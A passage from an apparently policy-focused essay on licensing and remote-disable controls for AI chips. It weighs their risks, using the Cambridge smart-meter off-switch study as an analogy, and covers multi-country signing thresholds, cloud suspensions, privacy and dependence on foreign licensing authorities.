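To stop chips that need licences, an attacker would have to block renewals, perhaps by disabling the licence server. Operators with 30 days left on their licences would have that long to solve the problem. Expiring licences give less protection against a government that abuses its own power, because it can refuse to renew them.

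Theft of the firmware key is a further danger. The thief could sign an update that left every chip unable to start, whether or not the chips needed licences. Operators currently decide when to install updates, so they could wait to see how an update affected others. CNAS's proposed security module would remove that choice by blocking a chip until its firmware was up to date. This would prevent owners from ignoring security fixes, but a malicious or faulty update would also reach more chips.

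### The warning from electricity meters

Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, security researchers at Cambridge, examined a similar danger in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010). Energy companies were about to install hundreds of millions of smart electricity meters with remote off switches. The companies mainly wanted the switches for customers who didn't pay their bills. Moving such a customer to a prepayment meter could require a court order and a home visit, so a remote command would be much cheaper.

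Anderson and Fuloria feared that somebody could take over the central control system, order every meter to cut the supply, and then change the meters' cryptographic keys so that the energy company couldn't turn them back on. Tens of millions of households could lose power, some for weeks, while electricians bypassed the meters by hand. The attacker might be a hostile state, a criminal demanding a ransom or an employee with legitimate access. A software bug could have the same effect. An internet provider can send technicians to repair 100 broken routers, but no company could do that for eight million meters.

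A companion paper, *On the security economics of electricity metering*, explains that an energy company wants to be able to disable any meter, but a prudent government has reason to worry about that power. Britain expected to spend about £16 billion replacing 47 million meters, at perhaps £350 each.

Losing AI data centres would be less dangerous than losing electricity, at least for now. But licensed chips would share the features that made the meters vulnerable. A great many devices would depend on a few keys, and their owners would have no simple way to override the controls. The safeguards that Anderson and Fuloria discuss could work for chips too, but each would make enforcement slower or more complicated.

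| Safeguard | For electricity meters | Possible version for AI chips | Drawback for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 14 days before a move to prepayment | 14 days before a licence lapses | A training run could finish in that time |
| Reserve | A button that releases about 20 kilowatt-hours | A spare licence lasting a few days | Offenders get the extra days too |
| Rate limit | A few thousand transfers between companies a day | A daily cap on refused renewals | At 1,000 chips a day, stopping 20,000 takes 20 days |
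| Backup key | A second key, locked in a vault | The same | Somebody has to guard another key |

The 14-day notice period suits ordinary disputes, such as a late report, but would be hard to accept for an urgent stop order. A regulator could keep 14 days as the normal rule and allow a faster stop only if a court or several other authorities agreed.

Anderson and Fuloria also looked for ways to avoid using the switch. During a power shortage, a company could raise a customer's price from 15p to 150p per kilowatt-hour for two hours instead of cutting the supply. Slowing a developer's chips during an investigation would be a similar compromise.

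### Open designs and approval by several parties

Anderson and Fuloria recommended publishing the meters' design and test plan so that outsiders could look for flaws. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes the same for guarantee processors, which would be fully open source and auditable so that every party to an agreement could trust them. An open design would let Chinese engineers look for a hidden off switch before accepting the chip, but they would still have to trust the factory to follow the design.

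Open designs also don't stop the licence holder's government from using its power unfairly. Dividing that power could help. Under Representative Foster's scheme, any four of six countries could issue a licence together. But the rule for who can issue licences also determines who can block them, as the table shows.

| Signatures needed for a licence, out of six | Countries needed to block it |
|---|---|
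| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 |

If all six countries had to sign, any one of them could shut down the chips by refusing. If one signature were enough, a single government could license its own companies without the others' agreement. Foster's choice of four avoids both problems and still works when two countries don't respond, but any three could shut down a rival's chips by refusing to renew the licence.

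Ansari describes the reverse arrangement, in which several independent countries would have to agree before anyone could disable a chip. This would make owners safer from political pressure, but the order might never reach a chip that smugglers had taken offline.

Ansari leaves open who would jointly approve training runs, how the signatories' keys would be managed and what would happen if a signature were missing. He considers remote shutdown a research problem technically and "speculative" politically, because many states would not accept it.

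### The same power in cloud software

Cloud providers already have an off switch for their tenants, and much of Nvidia's argument applies to it. An intruder with a provider's administrative powers could suspend thousands of customers at once, and the provider's own staff could do it by mistake. Reber's parking-brake example doesn't fit as well, because tenants rent the hardware and have agreed to terms that allow the provider to take it back.

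The biggest difference is that a company unfairly suspended by one cloud provider, such as Microsoft, can rent machines from Amazon or a local provider. If a chip authority refuses to renew licences, changing provider doesn't help, because every provider's controlled chips depend on the same authority. But a company that deserved its suspension can also switch cloud providers, which makes cloud enforcement easier to evade.

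A government could close that gap by requiring all providers to refuse the same customers. If it listed a company by mistake, no other provider could serve that company, and the cloud rule would affect it much as a kill switch would. Notice and appeal matter more when customers have fewer alternatives. The provider could give its reasons in writing and let the customer download its files, which would have helped Nayara Energy during its suspension. In an emergency, the provider could suspend service first, and an independent body could hear the case within a few days.

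Even without any switch, chip suppliers have power over their customers. Infobae reports that in 2026 Nvidia withdrew approval from half of the Asian firms it had pre-approved to buy its chips, and asked buyers not to rent more than half of their computing capacity to Chinese companies. Machines already in service kept running, but a cloud company that can't buy new chips may not stay competitive for long.

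Nvidia's new compliance and security structure adds to the concern because the chief compliance officer, the chief security officer and the head of a new national-security team will all answer to the chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Infobae, Reuters said this could raise questions about concentrating power in one person. The compliance officer will also report to the board, which should provide some check.

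### Privacy and dependence on other countries

Licensing chips gives an authority the most power over a machine, though it may require the least information about the user. A basic licence server needs only the chip's identity and its allowance. But a cloud provider enforcing the customer limit has to know who the customer is, who owns it and how many chips it uses.

| Approach | What outsiders learn | Who can interrupt the work | Main way out |
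|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud software | The customer's identity, owners and usage | The provider | Another provider |
| Attestation | The chip's identity and firmware | Whoever holds something the operator needs, such as a key | Keep using the machines without it |
| Embedded licence | The chip's identity and allowance | Whoever issues licences | An appeal, or older chips |
| Guarantee processor | The facts that the rules require the owner to prove | Whoever controls the rules and licences | An appeal, or older chips |

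Even usage records can reveal commercial secrets. A rival who saw that a developer had moved 20,000 chips to a single job could guess that a new model was coming. Fleet Intelligence raises a similar worry because it sends its readings to a service that Nvidia hosts. Ansari notes that privacy law on transferring data to the United States is a further complication for European customers.

A guarantee processor is supposed to avoid this problem by keeping the model and data private. Ansari is cautious about such promises because there is a trade-off between privacy and verification. An inspector who learns only that a run was "within the limit" is less likely to notice if the developer miscounted.

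A government that relies on an American cloud provider can lose access if the provider or the US government withdraws it. Building a national data centre reduces that risk today, because American chips keep working after delivery. If those chips needed licences from abroad, the country would still need foreign permission to use its own data centre.

This power would be spread unevenly, according to research by Lehdonvirta and colleagues that Ansari cites. Countries in what they call the "Compute South" have less influence over how AI develops, and those in the "Compute Desert" have little prospect of using compute rules to influence it. The most ambitious hardware proposals are aimed at agreements between countries, where Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect the technology to offer its most distinctive advantages. But according to Ansari, Petrie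 and his colleagues have acknowledged that fully automatic checks on the device are unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see them as violating their sovereignty.

Countries that object strongly enough may buy chips from other makers or develop their own. Ansari cites a game-theory study in which overly strict export controls sped up a rival's own innovation. If a fifth of new chips came from makers that left the control out, the controlled share in the earlier example would reach 75 per cent after four years instead of 94, and it could never rise above 80.
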